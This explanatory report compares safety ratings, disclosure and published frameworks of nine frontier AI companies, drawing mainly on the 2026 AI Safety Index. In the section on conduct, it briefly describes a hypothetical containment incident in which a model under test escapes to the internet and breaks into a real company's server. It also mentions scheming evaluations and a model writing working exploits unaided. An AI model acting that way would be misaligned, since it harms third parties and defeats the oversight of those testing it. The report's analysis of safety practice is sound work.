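# Safety practices of established AI labs and newer frontier companies compared

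## The companies, the question and the terms

A small number of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Some of these companies ran large research groups for years before they had much to sell. Others started or grew quickly around the time ChatGPT became popular, in late 2022 and 2023, and came close to the leaders within two or three years. Models from both kinds of company can now write working software and find security holes in other people's. The companies still largely decide which tests to run before a release, how bad a result has to be to cause concern, and whether to wait. So it matters to regulators, business customers and prospective employees whether the companies with long-established research groups behave more safely than the newcomers.

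It's harder than it looks to check whether established AI labs are safer than newer frontier companies. Most people would probably guess that they are, which is reasonable, but "safer" can mean several things that don't always go together, and the two groups differ in country, ownership and money as well as in research.

### The nine companies

The main current rating, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine companies. The Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, picked them mainly for their models' strength on a public leaderboard in April 2026 and their continued investment. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition although DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time.

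The table below depends on two terms. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at its release. GPT-4 was one in March 2023 but wouldn't be one if it were released today. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Claude Fable 5 is not open-weight, because customers can only send it requests over the internet.

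| Company | Founded | Parent or controlling owner | Home country | Main models open-weight? | First model at GPT-4's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2010, as DeepMind | Alphabet | UK and US | No | Gemini 1.5 Pro (February 2024) |
| OpenAI | 2015 | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | US | No | GPT-4 (March 2023) |
| Anthropic | 2021 | None | US | No | Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) |
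| Meta | 2013 (its AI research group) | Meta Platforms, which Mark Zuckerberg controls | US | Yes for Llama, no for Muse Spark (2026) | Llama 3.1-405B (July 2024) |
| xAI | 2023 | SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls | US | No | Grok-2 (August 2024) |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Liang Wenfeng, founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer | China | Yes | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) |
| Mistral | 2023 | None | France | Some | Mistral Large 2 (July 2024) |
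| Z.ai | 2019, as Zhipu | None; began at Tsinghua University | China | Yes | GLM-4.6 (September 2025) |
| Alibaba Cloud (Qwen models) | 2009; first Qwen models 2023 | Alibaba Group | China | Some; the largest are not | Qwen2.5-72B (September 2024) |

The last column gives each company's first model scored by Epoch AI to match the original GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into one capability score per model, and GPT-4 held the top score for about a year. The threshold is crude and lenient towards late arrivals, which could reach it while still well behind the leading models. When DeepSeek-V3 passed it, OpenAI had just released o1, which scored almost six points higher than DeepSeek-V3 and some sixteen points higher than GPT-4. Z.ai's GLM-4.6 was about nine points behind GPT-5. Epoch has no score for GLM-4.5, which Z.ai released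 in August 2025, so Z.ai may have matched GPT-4 earlier than the table shows. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B missed the threshold by less than half a point in June 2024.

How close a company is to the frontier also depends on how it is measured. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put xAI second in March, just behind Anthropic and level with Google, on the Arena leaderboard, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they like better. A month later Epoch AI, which scores models on benchmark tasks, put xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta about nine points below OpenAI's best model. The benchmark tasks seem the better guide to how dangerous a model is, though neither measure was designed to assess danger.

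The nine companies also aren't a complete list. Epoch scored Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, slightly above Z.ai's GLM-5.1 in April 2026, but the Institute's index doesn't include Moonshot. Findings based on five newer companies therefore cover only those five.

One of the nine companies, xAI, has had three names this year. SpaceX announced on 2 February 2026 that it was buying xAI (Tamsut, 2026, *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*). The deal valued xAI at $250 billion, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). In May Musk said that xAI would stop being a separate company, and in July it was renamed SpaceXAI, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). In October, after President Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence", Musk announced another change,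 to SpaceXSI (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). By the end of that month SpaceX was running a partner programme under the new name (Kovar, 2026, *SpaceX Launches Grok AI Partner Program*). The rest of this report calls the company xAI, as the Future of Life Institute still did in July.

### Four things called safety

People who argue about which AI company is safest are often talking about different things. One has read the policies, another remembers a scandal, and a third has tested whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent. It helps to separate what a company promises, what it discloses, what it does, and how its models behave.

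Promises are the easiest to compare because companies publish them. The main document is the *safety framework*, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does when it finds them. A framework sets *thresholds*, the levels of capability or risk at which the company has to strengthen its protections. For instance, a company might decide that once a model can guide someone with no training through making a dangerous virus, it will tighten security around the model and block questions about making such viruses. Some frameworks have also contained a *pause commitment*, a promise to stop developing or releasing a model when safeguards fall short. In the virus example, the company might promise not to release the model if it can't reliably block those questions.

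Companies can easily make promises and later withdraw them. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models but gradually dropped the bans between 2024 and 2026. A comparison of usage policies made in 2023 would now be out of date.

Disclosure is what the company lets outsiders see. Companies usually disclose through a *system card*, a document published with a model that reports its safety tests and their results. A system card might report that the model refused most requests for help with malware but complied when the user claimed to be a security researcher. Publishing that result is good disclosure, even though it reflects badly on the model. A company that publishes nothing avoids the embarrassment, which is a problem for any comparison built on public documents. The Institute acknowledges that, in its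 own index, it finds it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume that what companies report officially is true.

What a company actually does includes its testing, whether or not it publishes the results. A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. For example, testers might give the model a copy of vulnerable software and see whether it can break in. *External testing* is safety testing by people outside the company, before or after release, as when a government body gets access to a model two weeks before the public does. A tester that relies on one client's contracts for its income is less independent than a government body, so in 2026 the Institute began asking companies to state their financial and governance ties to each external evaluator and whether the evaluator depends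 on them for business.

Conduct also covers what happens when things go wrong. A *containment incident* occurs when a model under test or in training acts on outside systems without authorization. Suppose testers tell a model to attack a practice server, and it gets onto the open internet and breaks into a real company's server. That incident should count as evidence about both the model and the people who built a test environment it could get out of.

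Finally, outsiders can test the models' behaviour for themselves. They usually test a model with *safeguards*, which are measures that limit harmful use, such as trained refusals, account monitoring or filters that block requests about nerve agents. Users of an open-weight model can leave off the filters and, with some further training, remove most of the refusals too. The same test can therefore measure quite different things at two companies, so a fair tester has to say which version of the product they tested.

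The four differ often enough that one can't stand in for another. The Institute found that Meta had a whistleblowing policy of reasonable quality but was actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. xAI has a framework with thresholds, but the Institute found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to the release decision. Alibaba Cloud had published no framework, yet its models did better on safety benchmarks than the Institute had expected. The Institute also concluded that at both established and newer companies (Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI), leaders' reassuring public statements diverged from their companies' commercial conduct and stance on legislation.

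### Why research depth might help, and why it might not

*Research depth* here means how many experienced researchers a company has and how many of them work on safety. A company with several hundred experienced researchers and whole teams working on safety has more depth than one with the same revenue and three people working on safety. There are decent arguments that depth should make a company safer, but each has a reply that is about as good.

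The plainest argument for depth concerns testing. To find out whether a model can do something dangerous, testers have to draw out its best performance, which researchers call elicitation. A tester who does this badly gets a weak result and wrongly concludes that the model is harmless. The Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with strong elicitation in its tests for scheming (deceiving its overseers in pursuit of a goal) and for the ability to do AI research unaided. At xAI it found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" and no test data on AI research ability, and it told the company to build a substantial team. If xAI didn't run the tests because it lacked the team, then depth directly affects whether such testing gets done.

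But labs that are good at testing models also tend to be good at building them. The Institute's own account of early 2026 centers on Anthropic's Mythos, a model that found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across almost every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance. When Anthropic released a safeguarded successor in June, the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days. A company with weak researchers could not have built such a model. So a lab can take more care over each model than its rivals do and still add more risk to the world. Most of the available evidence is about care and is a much weaker guide to total risk.

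A second argument is that researchers object. In 2024 a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold these companies to account. On that view, a large staff who understand the risks and could easily find work elsewhere restrains a company, but only if somebody has to listen to them. The Institute asked OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the company's own Safety Advisory Group, and it could not establish which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment without the executives. It also complained that the frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits. Together, these criticisms are a warning about companies that trust their own judgement too far, which is probably more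 tempting for a company that employs many experts.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) counts the market among the forces that can reward care, because customers avoid products they believe to be unsafe. Reputation should therefore matter more to an established lab, with a name and large customers, than to a start-up. But the paper's main claim is that competition can push companies to spend too little on safety even when all of them would prefer to spend more. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The Institute names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as the four companies that have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, and some of them had made their pledges depend on what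 competitors do.

That last fact counts against the idea that depth protects a company from commercial pressure. It counts for less than it first appears to, because DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no published framework to weaken, and a company that partly breaks a promise may still do more than one that never made any.

These arguments can't settle the matter, and even a clear gap between the two groups wouldn't show that research depth caused it. The cause could be a *confounder*, which is another difference between the groups that affects safety. Country is the obvious confounder, since three of the five newer companies are Chinese and none of the established ones is. The Institute gave its reviewers background on Chinese regulation because it worried that they would judge Chinese companies by American and European habits of voluntary self-governance and public documentation. If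 Chinese companies publish less because their habits differ, they'll look worse on disclosure regardless of how many researchers they employ.

### A provisional grouping

By default, an *established lab* is Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, and a *newer entrant* is xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai or Alibaba's Qwen group. The division is based on the depth of the research staff, and the table shows why founding date would not work. Anthropic was founded in 2021, two years after Z.ai, but it counts as established because its founders brought years of research with them from OpenAI. Meta's research group dates from 2013, before OpenAI existed, but its age doesn't indicate how many of its people work on safety today. Mistral's founders came from DeepMind and Meta, so one could argue for counting it as established too.

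The comparison covers only nine companies, so moving one to the other group can change the result. If the established labs look safer only when Anthropic is counted among them, the finding is about Anthropic rather than established labs in general. Any conclusion based on the default grouping is provisional until someone has tried the alternatives.

It makes sense to start with the external ratings, which are quick to read but easy to misread. Next come, in order, the companies' frameworks, what each company tested and published when it released a model, its incidents and how it responded to them, and direct tests of the models. It is worth measuring research depth properly and regrouping the companies by it only after those differences are established. The last step is to see how much of the gap remains after allowing for mission, funding and control, and then for country, open release and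 distance from the frontier.

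## Reading the external safety ratings

The quickest way to compare the nine companies is to look up their grades in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, where the four established labs take the top four places. Some of that result holds up, but some of it depends on how the Institute gathers its evidence and on which companies choose to help.

### How the Institute arrives at a grade

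The Future of Life Institute starts from 37 indicators, each covering one practice or result, such as external testing before a model's release or the model's score on TrustLLM, a trustworthiness benchmark. The Institute's staff collect evidence for each indicator from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. On 20 April 2026, they also emailed the companies a 35-question survey to learn what public documents leave out, such as how a company protects whistleblowers. They stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

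The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment (six indicators), current harms (nine), information sharing (ten), safety frameworks (four), governance (four) and existential safety (four). Existential safety here means a company's plans and research for staying in control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The safety framework indicators come from SaferAI, a nonprofit that also publishes its own scores for the frameworks.

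Seven outside reviewers then read the evidence. They include Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Reviewers grade the domains they know about, on the American scale from A (4.0 points) to F (0), using a fixed description of what each grade means. In the current harms domain, for instance, a C means occasional moderate failures with serious harms mostly under control, and a D means frequent failures with serious harms poorly controlled. The reviewers decide how much each indicator counts. The Institute averages their grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

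The domains count equally, so the four governance indicators together carry as much weight as the ten on information sharing. Existential safety makes up a sixth of the grade, although the Institute notes that the leading governance frameworks don't explicitly cover it. Someone choosing a chatbot for a school might reasonably care less about that domain and more about current harms.

The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed, but they can estimate how much one reviewer's opinion matters. If all seven reviewers graded a domain and one changed a company's grade by a whole letter, the overall score would move by about 0.02 (one point divided by seven reviewers and then by six domains). It would move more if fewer reviewers graded that domain. Readers therefore can't conclude anything from a difference of one or two hundredths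 between companies, but erasing a half-point difference would require grade changes across much of the panel.

### The July 2026 scores and the earlier editions

The table sets the July 2026 results beside those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), the edition before.

| Company | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Score, December 2025 | Change | Rank, December to July | Answered the 2026 survey? |
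|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.67 | −0.01 | 1st to 1st | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.31 | −0.03 | 2nd to 2nd | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 2.08 | −0.07 | 3rd to 3rd | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.10 | +0.22 | 6th to 4th | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 1.12 | −0.24 | 5th to 5th | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | 0.98 | −0.11 | 8th to 6th | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.17 | −0.52 | 4th to 7th | No |
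| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 1.02 | −0.55 | 7th to 8th | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not rated | – | New, 9th | No |

In July the established labs averaged 2.07 and the newer entrants 0.64, a gap of about 1.4 grade points, or roughly the difference between a C and a high F. The largest drop between neighboring companies on the list, 0.69 points, is between Google DeepMind and Meta, both established labs.

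The numerical scores are more informative than the letter grades. A C+ starts at 2.3 and a D-, the lowest passing grade, at 0.7, so OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C by losing 0.03 points, and xAI fails by 0.05. The text of the July edition gives OpenAI a C+, but the grade table lists a C, which matches the company's score of 2.28. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported a C.

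Ranks can mislead too. Alibaba climbed two places although its score fell, because the scores of xAI and DeepSeek fell much further. DeepSeek lost slightly more points than xAI but dropped only one place. In December the companies from fourth to eighth were within 0.19 points of each other, so xAI's fourth place was not a meaningful lead. Its score has nearly halved since then, which is a real decline, at least as a change in grades. It lost most in governance (D to F) and information sharing (C to D). Meta improved in four of the six domains, most in information sharing (D- to D+), and got worse in current harms.

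The index covered six companies in its first edition in late 2024, seven in July 2025, eight in December 2025 and nine in July 2026. Anthropic got a C+ in July 2025 as well, and OpenAI got a C, according to *Ocjene sigurnosti umjetne inteligencije vodećih tvrtki*, a summary of that edition by the Croatian technology site Bug.hr. Z.ai and DeepSeek got failing grades, and DeepSeek then rose to 1.02 and fell back to 0.47 within a year. Some of that movement probably comes from changes in the grading or the available evidence, since the company's safety practices seem unlikely to have improved that much and then collapsed.

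For the eight companies in both editions, the gap between the two groups grew from about 0.97 points in December to 1.35 in July. The established labs hardly moved (2.04 to 2.07), while the four newer entrants fell from 1.07 to 0.72. The newcomers may have become less careful, or the reviewers may have become stricter as the models became more dangerous, which would lower the scores of companies with little safety work to show. Risk-assessment grades offer some support for the second explanation, since they fell at six of the eight companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which both went from B to C+. The Institute also added a reviewer and two indicators between the editions, so the two sets of scores aren't perfectly comparable.

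The July grades were still the latest on 4 December 2026. No Winter 2026 edition had come out by then, although the previous winter edition was published on 2 December 2025. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a different index with a very similar name, the Artificial Analysis Safety Index. It measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, so a company could do well on it without a whistleblowing policy or an emergency plan.

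The July grades also cover only what the companies had done by 3 June. For example, the Institute examined Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which came before Fable 5, and DeepSeek's V3.2, which came before V4. Anyone using the index in a purchasing or policy decision should check what the companies have done since then.

### Where the gap is large and where it is small

An overall gap of 1.4 could come from a moderate difference in every domain or a large difference in two or three. The Institute publishes only letter grades for the domains, but these can be converted back into points. In risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ (2.3) and Meta got a D+ (1.3), an average of 2.05. Among the newer entrants, xAI got a D- (0.7) and the other four got an F, an average of 0.14, so the gap is 1.91. The same calculation for every domain gives this table.

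| Domain | Established labs | Newer entrants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 2.05 | 0.14 | 1.91 |
| Governance and accountability | 2.00 | 0.14 | 1.86 |
| Safety frameworks | 2.18 | 0.48 | 1.70 |
| Information sharing | 2.50 | 0.88 | 1.62 |
| Current harms | 1.85 | 0.82 | 1.03 |
| Existential safety | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

This method gives every company a lower overall score than the Institute does. Anthropic's six letters convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, while the Institute gives it 2.66. The other eight companies come out 0.06 to 0.31 points too low. The Institute must be rounding its letters down, so an F can stand for anything below 0.7. This especially lowers the averages of companies with many Fs, so using the letters slightly exaggerates the overall gap (1.50 instead of 1.43). It also puts Alibaba ahead of Z.ai, which is another reason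 to treat them as tied. Differences in the table's second decimal aren't meaningful, but the differences between the top and bottom rows are too large to be caused by rounding.

On these figures, the established labs lead in all six domains, so no reweighting of the domains would put the newer entrants ahead. This is the index's strongest evidence in favour of the established labs. Even for readers who reject existential safety as a concern, the result holds, because excluding that domain slightly widens the gap.

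The gap in existential safety is small because no company does well. The text of the July edition gives C- as the highest grade, but the highest in the table is a D+, which Anthropic and OpenAI share. According to the Institute, the reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the three leaders, which scored higher only because of their research record and their support for outside researchers. Meta and all five newcomers got an F.

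The two largest gaps are in governance and risk assessment, where a company's score depends mainly on having something to show the reviewers. Most of the newer entrants offered little or nothing to assess on risk. In governance, the reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing information. Some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. All three got an F. Meta got a D+ despite its non-disparagement agreement, because it had a policy to examine. Grading the three companies lower is defensible, since a worker at a company with no reporting channel has little protection. But it means that the 1.9-point gap in governance partly reflects differences in documentation, as does the gap in risk assessment.

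The current harms domain should be closer to what users experience. It covers safety benchmarks, protections such as watermarks on AI-generated content, the company's record of incidents and, since July, its military work. The order changes in this domain, with Z.ai and Alibaba both getting a C- and Meta a D-. In December Meta had a D+, level with Alibaba and ahead of Z.ai.

In the current harms domain, Alibaba benefited from good benchmark results, while reviewers marked Meta down for its record on children's safety. One reviewer cited a $375 million verdict in New Mexico, where a jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children. That verdict is better evidence about Meta's social networks than about its AI models, Llama and Muse Spark. Companies with very large numbers of users also have more opportunities to harm someone and be sued for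 it. OpenAI and Google face wrongful-death lawsuits that the maker of a little-known chatbot might never face. The current harms grades may therefore make the established labs' models look worse than they are, while the governance and risk assessment grades may make the labs' conduct look better than it is. xAI and Mistral still got an F in current harms, and DeepSeek got a D-.

### Who answered the survey

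Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the 2026 survey and are the top five companies in the index. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer and hold the bottom four places.

Part of this comes from the scoring itself, because answering is one of the ten information-sharing indicators, but that can't account for much. If a reviewer weighted the ten equally, going from an F to an A on one of them would add 0.4 points to the domain score and less than 0.07 to the overall score. The gap between the two groups would change by even less, around 0.05 points, since one newer entrant also answered. The indicator could easily decide whether Z.ai or Alibaba comes fifth.

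The indirect effect is probably larger. Survey answers supply evidence for other indicators, especially on whistleblowing and external testing, where companies publish little. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblower policy. The Institute could credit Google DeepMind and Meta partly because they described theirs in the survey or had published related material, such as details of an anonymous hotline. Anthropic and Meta also reported that they had implemented most of their safety frameworks. The Institute takes such statements on trust, so a company can earn credit for practices it claims to follow but may not.

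Answering the survey can also hurt a company. OpenAI told the Institute that it has no written requirement to notify any outside body about serious incidents, and a company that doesn't respond avoids putting such an admission on record. It's also unclear whether answering itself raises ratings, because companies with better practices have more reason to fill in a long questionnaire. xAI had taken part in earlier surveys, skipped this one, and fell from fourth to seventh. The missing survey may have contributed, but the reviewers also objected to xAI's thin testing and to Grok's mass production of sexualised images.

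Another information-sharing indicator looks harder to justify, because it measures agreement with a policy more than safe practice. Companies earn credit if their people endorsed an October 2025 open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. A handful of current staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, but none of those companies' leaders did. Z.ai's chief executive signed, so the indicator favours a newcomer in this case. A company could test its models carefully or badly whatever its position on the ban.

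Mistral has objected to the whole exercise. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, a story from the news agency AFP, has the company responding that the index's framework doesn't suit its way of developing AI models. Some of Mistral's models are open-weight. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, told AFP that his organisation had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without getting an answer. (The same story gives DeepSeek fifth place and Z.ai eighth, which is the wrong way round.)

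Mistral is right about some indicators. One measures whether a company stops customers from training away a model's protections, which it can hardly do with an open-weight model. But releasing open-weight models can't explain most of Mistral's result. A company can publish a whistleblower policy however it releases its models. Mistral also promised to publish a safety framework when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and the Institute found none. Z.ai releases its models openly too, and its score is more than twice Mistral's.

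### Military use

One of the two indicators the Institute added in July covers how far a company supplies armed forces and what limits it sets on their use of its models. The reviewers used it mainly to criticise Anthropic, the top-ranked company in the index.

Anthropic began offering its Claude models to US intelligence and defence agencies in November 2024, through the data-analysis company Palantir. In July 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI each won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. But in February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the Pentagon's demand for a contract allowing "any lawful use". He insisted that the contract rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before applied to an American company, and Anthropic sued.

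On 28 February, a strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killed 175 to 180 people, most of them girls aged 7 to 12, according to the Institute's evidence sheet. The *Washington Post*'s reporting suggested that Claude may have played a part in the targeting, as a component of the Pentagon's Maven Smart System. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied this, and the US military was still investigating when the Institute finished its evidence sheet. Amodei said in June that he didn't know how the military had used Claude, but that such a use wouldn't break the company's rules because a human had made the final decision.

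Krishan (2026), in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, understandably treats this as the central contradiction of the index. The reviewers complained of "questionable military engagements", yet Anthropic got a B- in current harms, the best grade of the nine companies and up from its C+ in December. Since each reviewer gives a single grade for the whole domain, outsiders can't tell whether the military indicator lowered Anthropic's grade by half a letter or had no effect.

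The reviewers also applied the indicator unevenly, explicitly weighing military work only for Anthropic, as the Institute acknowledges. Mistral gets 10 to 15 percent of its revenue from defence, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has said that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business". OpenAI agreed to supply classified Pentagon networks in February and tightened the wording on surveillance only after a public backlash. On the evidence the Institute collected, Anthropic sets stricter limits than Mistral or OpenAI, and it drew the criticism because of one terrible event in which its role is uncertain.

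It's also debatable whether military work belongs in a safety rating. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* sensibly points out that the panel's view of these policy changes isn't evidence that military use by itself makes a model unsafe. A reader who thinks democracies need good military AI will see a well-supervised contract as harmless or even desirable, while someone who worries about machines choosing targets will see it as among the worst things on the list. Either way, the indicator doesn't separate the established labs from the newer companies, because xAI and Mistral have sought defence work, as the established labs have since dropping their bans. US officials have accused the three Chinese companies of helping China's military, which Z.ai and Alibaba deny.

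### Two other assessments

Other organisations have rated some of the same companies, and their results help to show how much depends on the choice of indicators.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), a Stanford-led study, scores 13 AI companies out of 100 only on how much they disclose. A company earns points for explaining where its training data came from, how much computing power it used or how people use its models, even if the answers are unflattering. The index covers eight of the nine companies compared here, all but Z.ai, and their scores are mostly poor. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Amazon make up the middle tier, which averages 36. Mistral, xAI and the image company Midjourney make up the bottom tier, which averages 15, and xAI scored 14.

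The established labs again score higher on Wan and colleagues' index, but by a smaller margin. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average 30, which implies an average of about 40 for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Amazon. In the Future of Life Institute's information-sharing domain, DeepSeek and Alibaba earn less than a third of the points that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do. The two indexes measure different things. Half of the Institute's information-sharing indicators concern voluntary cooperation, such as signing codes of practice or answering the survey, which the leading labs do well. Wan and colleagues give more weight to training data, computing power and the effects of a model after release, and almost every company is secretive about these.

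The Stanford-led team also found that companies that wrote their own transparency reports for the index and discussed them with the researchers scored considerably higher than those that didn't. Anthropic answered the Institute's survey, but the Stanford-led team had to gather the information itself for Anthropic and five other companies: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Midjourney. Anthropic still disclosed nearly everything OpenAI did, as well as some things OpenAI didn't. So a company can refuse to take part in one rating and help with another, and refusing doesn't always put it at the bottom.

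The established labs' transparency scores fell between 2024 and 2025. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. Mistral lost 37. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had been the two most transparent, but by 2025 they were the two least transparent. The researchers rewrote many of the indicators for 2025, which probably explains some of the decline, but they also found companies withholding information that they used to publish.

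IBM came first with 95 points, more than twice the average. IBM and the next two companies, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, and none of the three is competing to build the most capable model. The five rated members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the four established labs and Amazon, all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. If that's right, customers and reputation may explain disclosure better than the number of experienced researchers does.

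UC Berkeley also produced a risk-management assessment in April 2026 comparing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta with recommended practices for general-purpose AI. According to eWeek, it found that these four established labs met the practices to varying degrees, and it called for better documentation and controls, including in risk assessment. Because the assessment included no newer companies, it doesn't show whether the established labs are safer than they are.

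## Comparing the published safety frameworks

In the July index, the established labs averaged about a C for their safety frameworks, and the newer entrants averaged an F. The grades don't show what a company would have to do if its next model turned out to be dangerous. A customer or regulator has to read the frameworks to learn that, but they are fairly short. Anthropic's is 21 pages long, and xAI's is shorter.

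It's best to compare the frameworks on the same points: which risks each one covers, where its thresholds are, what the company must do when a model crosses one, who decides, who can overrule them, and whether anyone outside the company checks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, has a similar list of nine elements, including when a company runs its tests and how it updates the policy. The verbs also matter. xAI says it "will" investigate a critical incident, but only that it "may" shut down the system involved.

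### Finding the version in force

Frameworks change often, so a comparison made a year ago may describe promises that have since been dropped. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, the fifth version in less than five months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is at version 3.1, from April 2026. xAI's current framework (2026) took effect on 30 June and is the company's fourth since February 2025, counting a draft. Anthropic's policy ends with a list of what changed in each version, but xAI provides no such list, so readers have to compare its old and new files line by line to find what it dropped.

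OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. In August 2026, the company announced that it was rewriting the framework after concluding that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the highest cyber threshold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It also paused some training, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. No new framework appeared among the posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page between 7 October and 9 November, so the 2025 version is probably still the one to read.

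In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. Anthropic also handles legal requirements in separate documents, while xAI has one framework for everything, which closely follows the EU's terminology. A comparison of xAI's framework with Anthropic's policy is therefore between a document written largely for regulators and a voluntary policy. Writing for regulators probably explains some of xAI's generic language.

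The legal template doesn't fully explain why xAI's framework lacks detail. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has nearly the same headings, and under one of them it sets out risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. xAI promises to review "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" but never lists them.

DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral still had no published safety framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Z.ai and Mistral had promised one by signing the Seoul commitments, which DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed.

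### Risks and thresholds

All five published frameworks cover biological and chemical weapons, but they differ on almost everything else. Anthropic has two thresholds for those weapons, one for AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one for automated research. It has no threshold for cyberattacks, despite Mythos's capabilities in that area. xAI covers cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Ranking the companies by the number of risks they cover might put xAI above Anthropic, which has the best grade.

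OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that improve themselves. It also tracked persuasion until April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk, but the 2026 governance framework included manipulation again. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its main framework in September 2025. Meta's first framework, published in February 2025, was narrower and covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

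Most of the companies sort dangerous capabilities into levels. At OpenAI, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical also needs them during development. Under Meta's 2025 framework, the company would hold back a high-risk model until it had reduced the risk, and would stop developing a critical-risk one. Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protections. In April 2026, it added a lower tier to its framework (Google DeepMind, 2025), Tracked Capability Levels, to spot less extreme risks sooner.

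A capability level is only useful if a company can admit to having reached it. OpenAI partly did so on 7 August, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Being unable to rule out a capability is a sensible trigger, because a company that waits for proof may learn of the danger from an attack.

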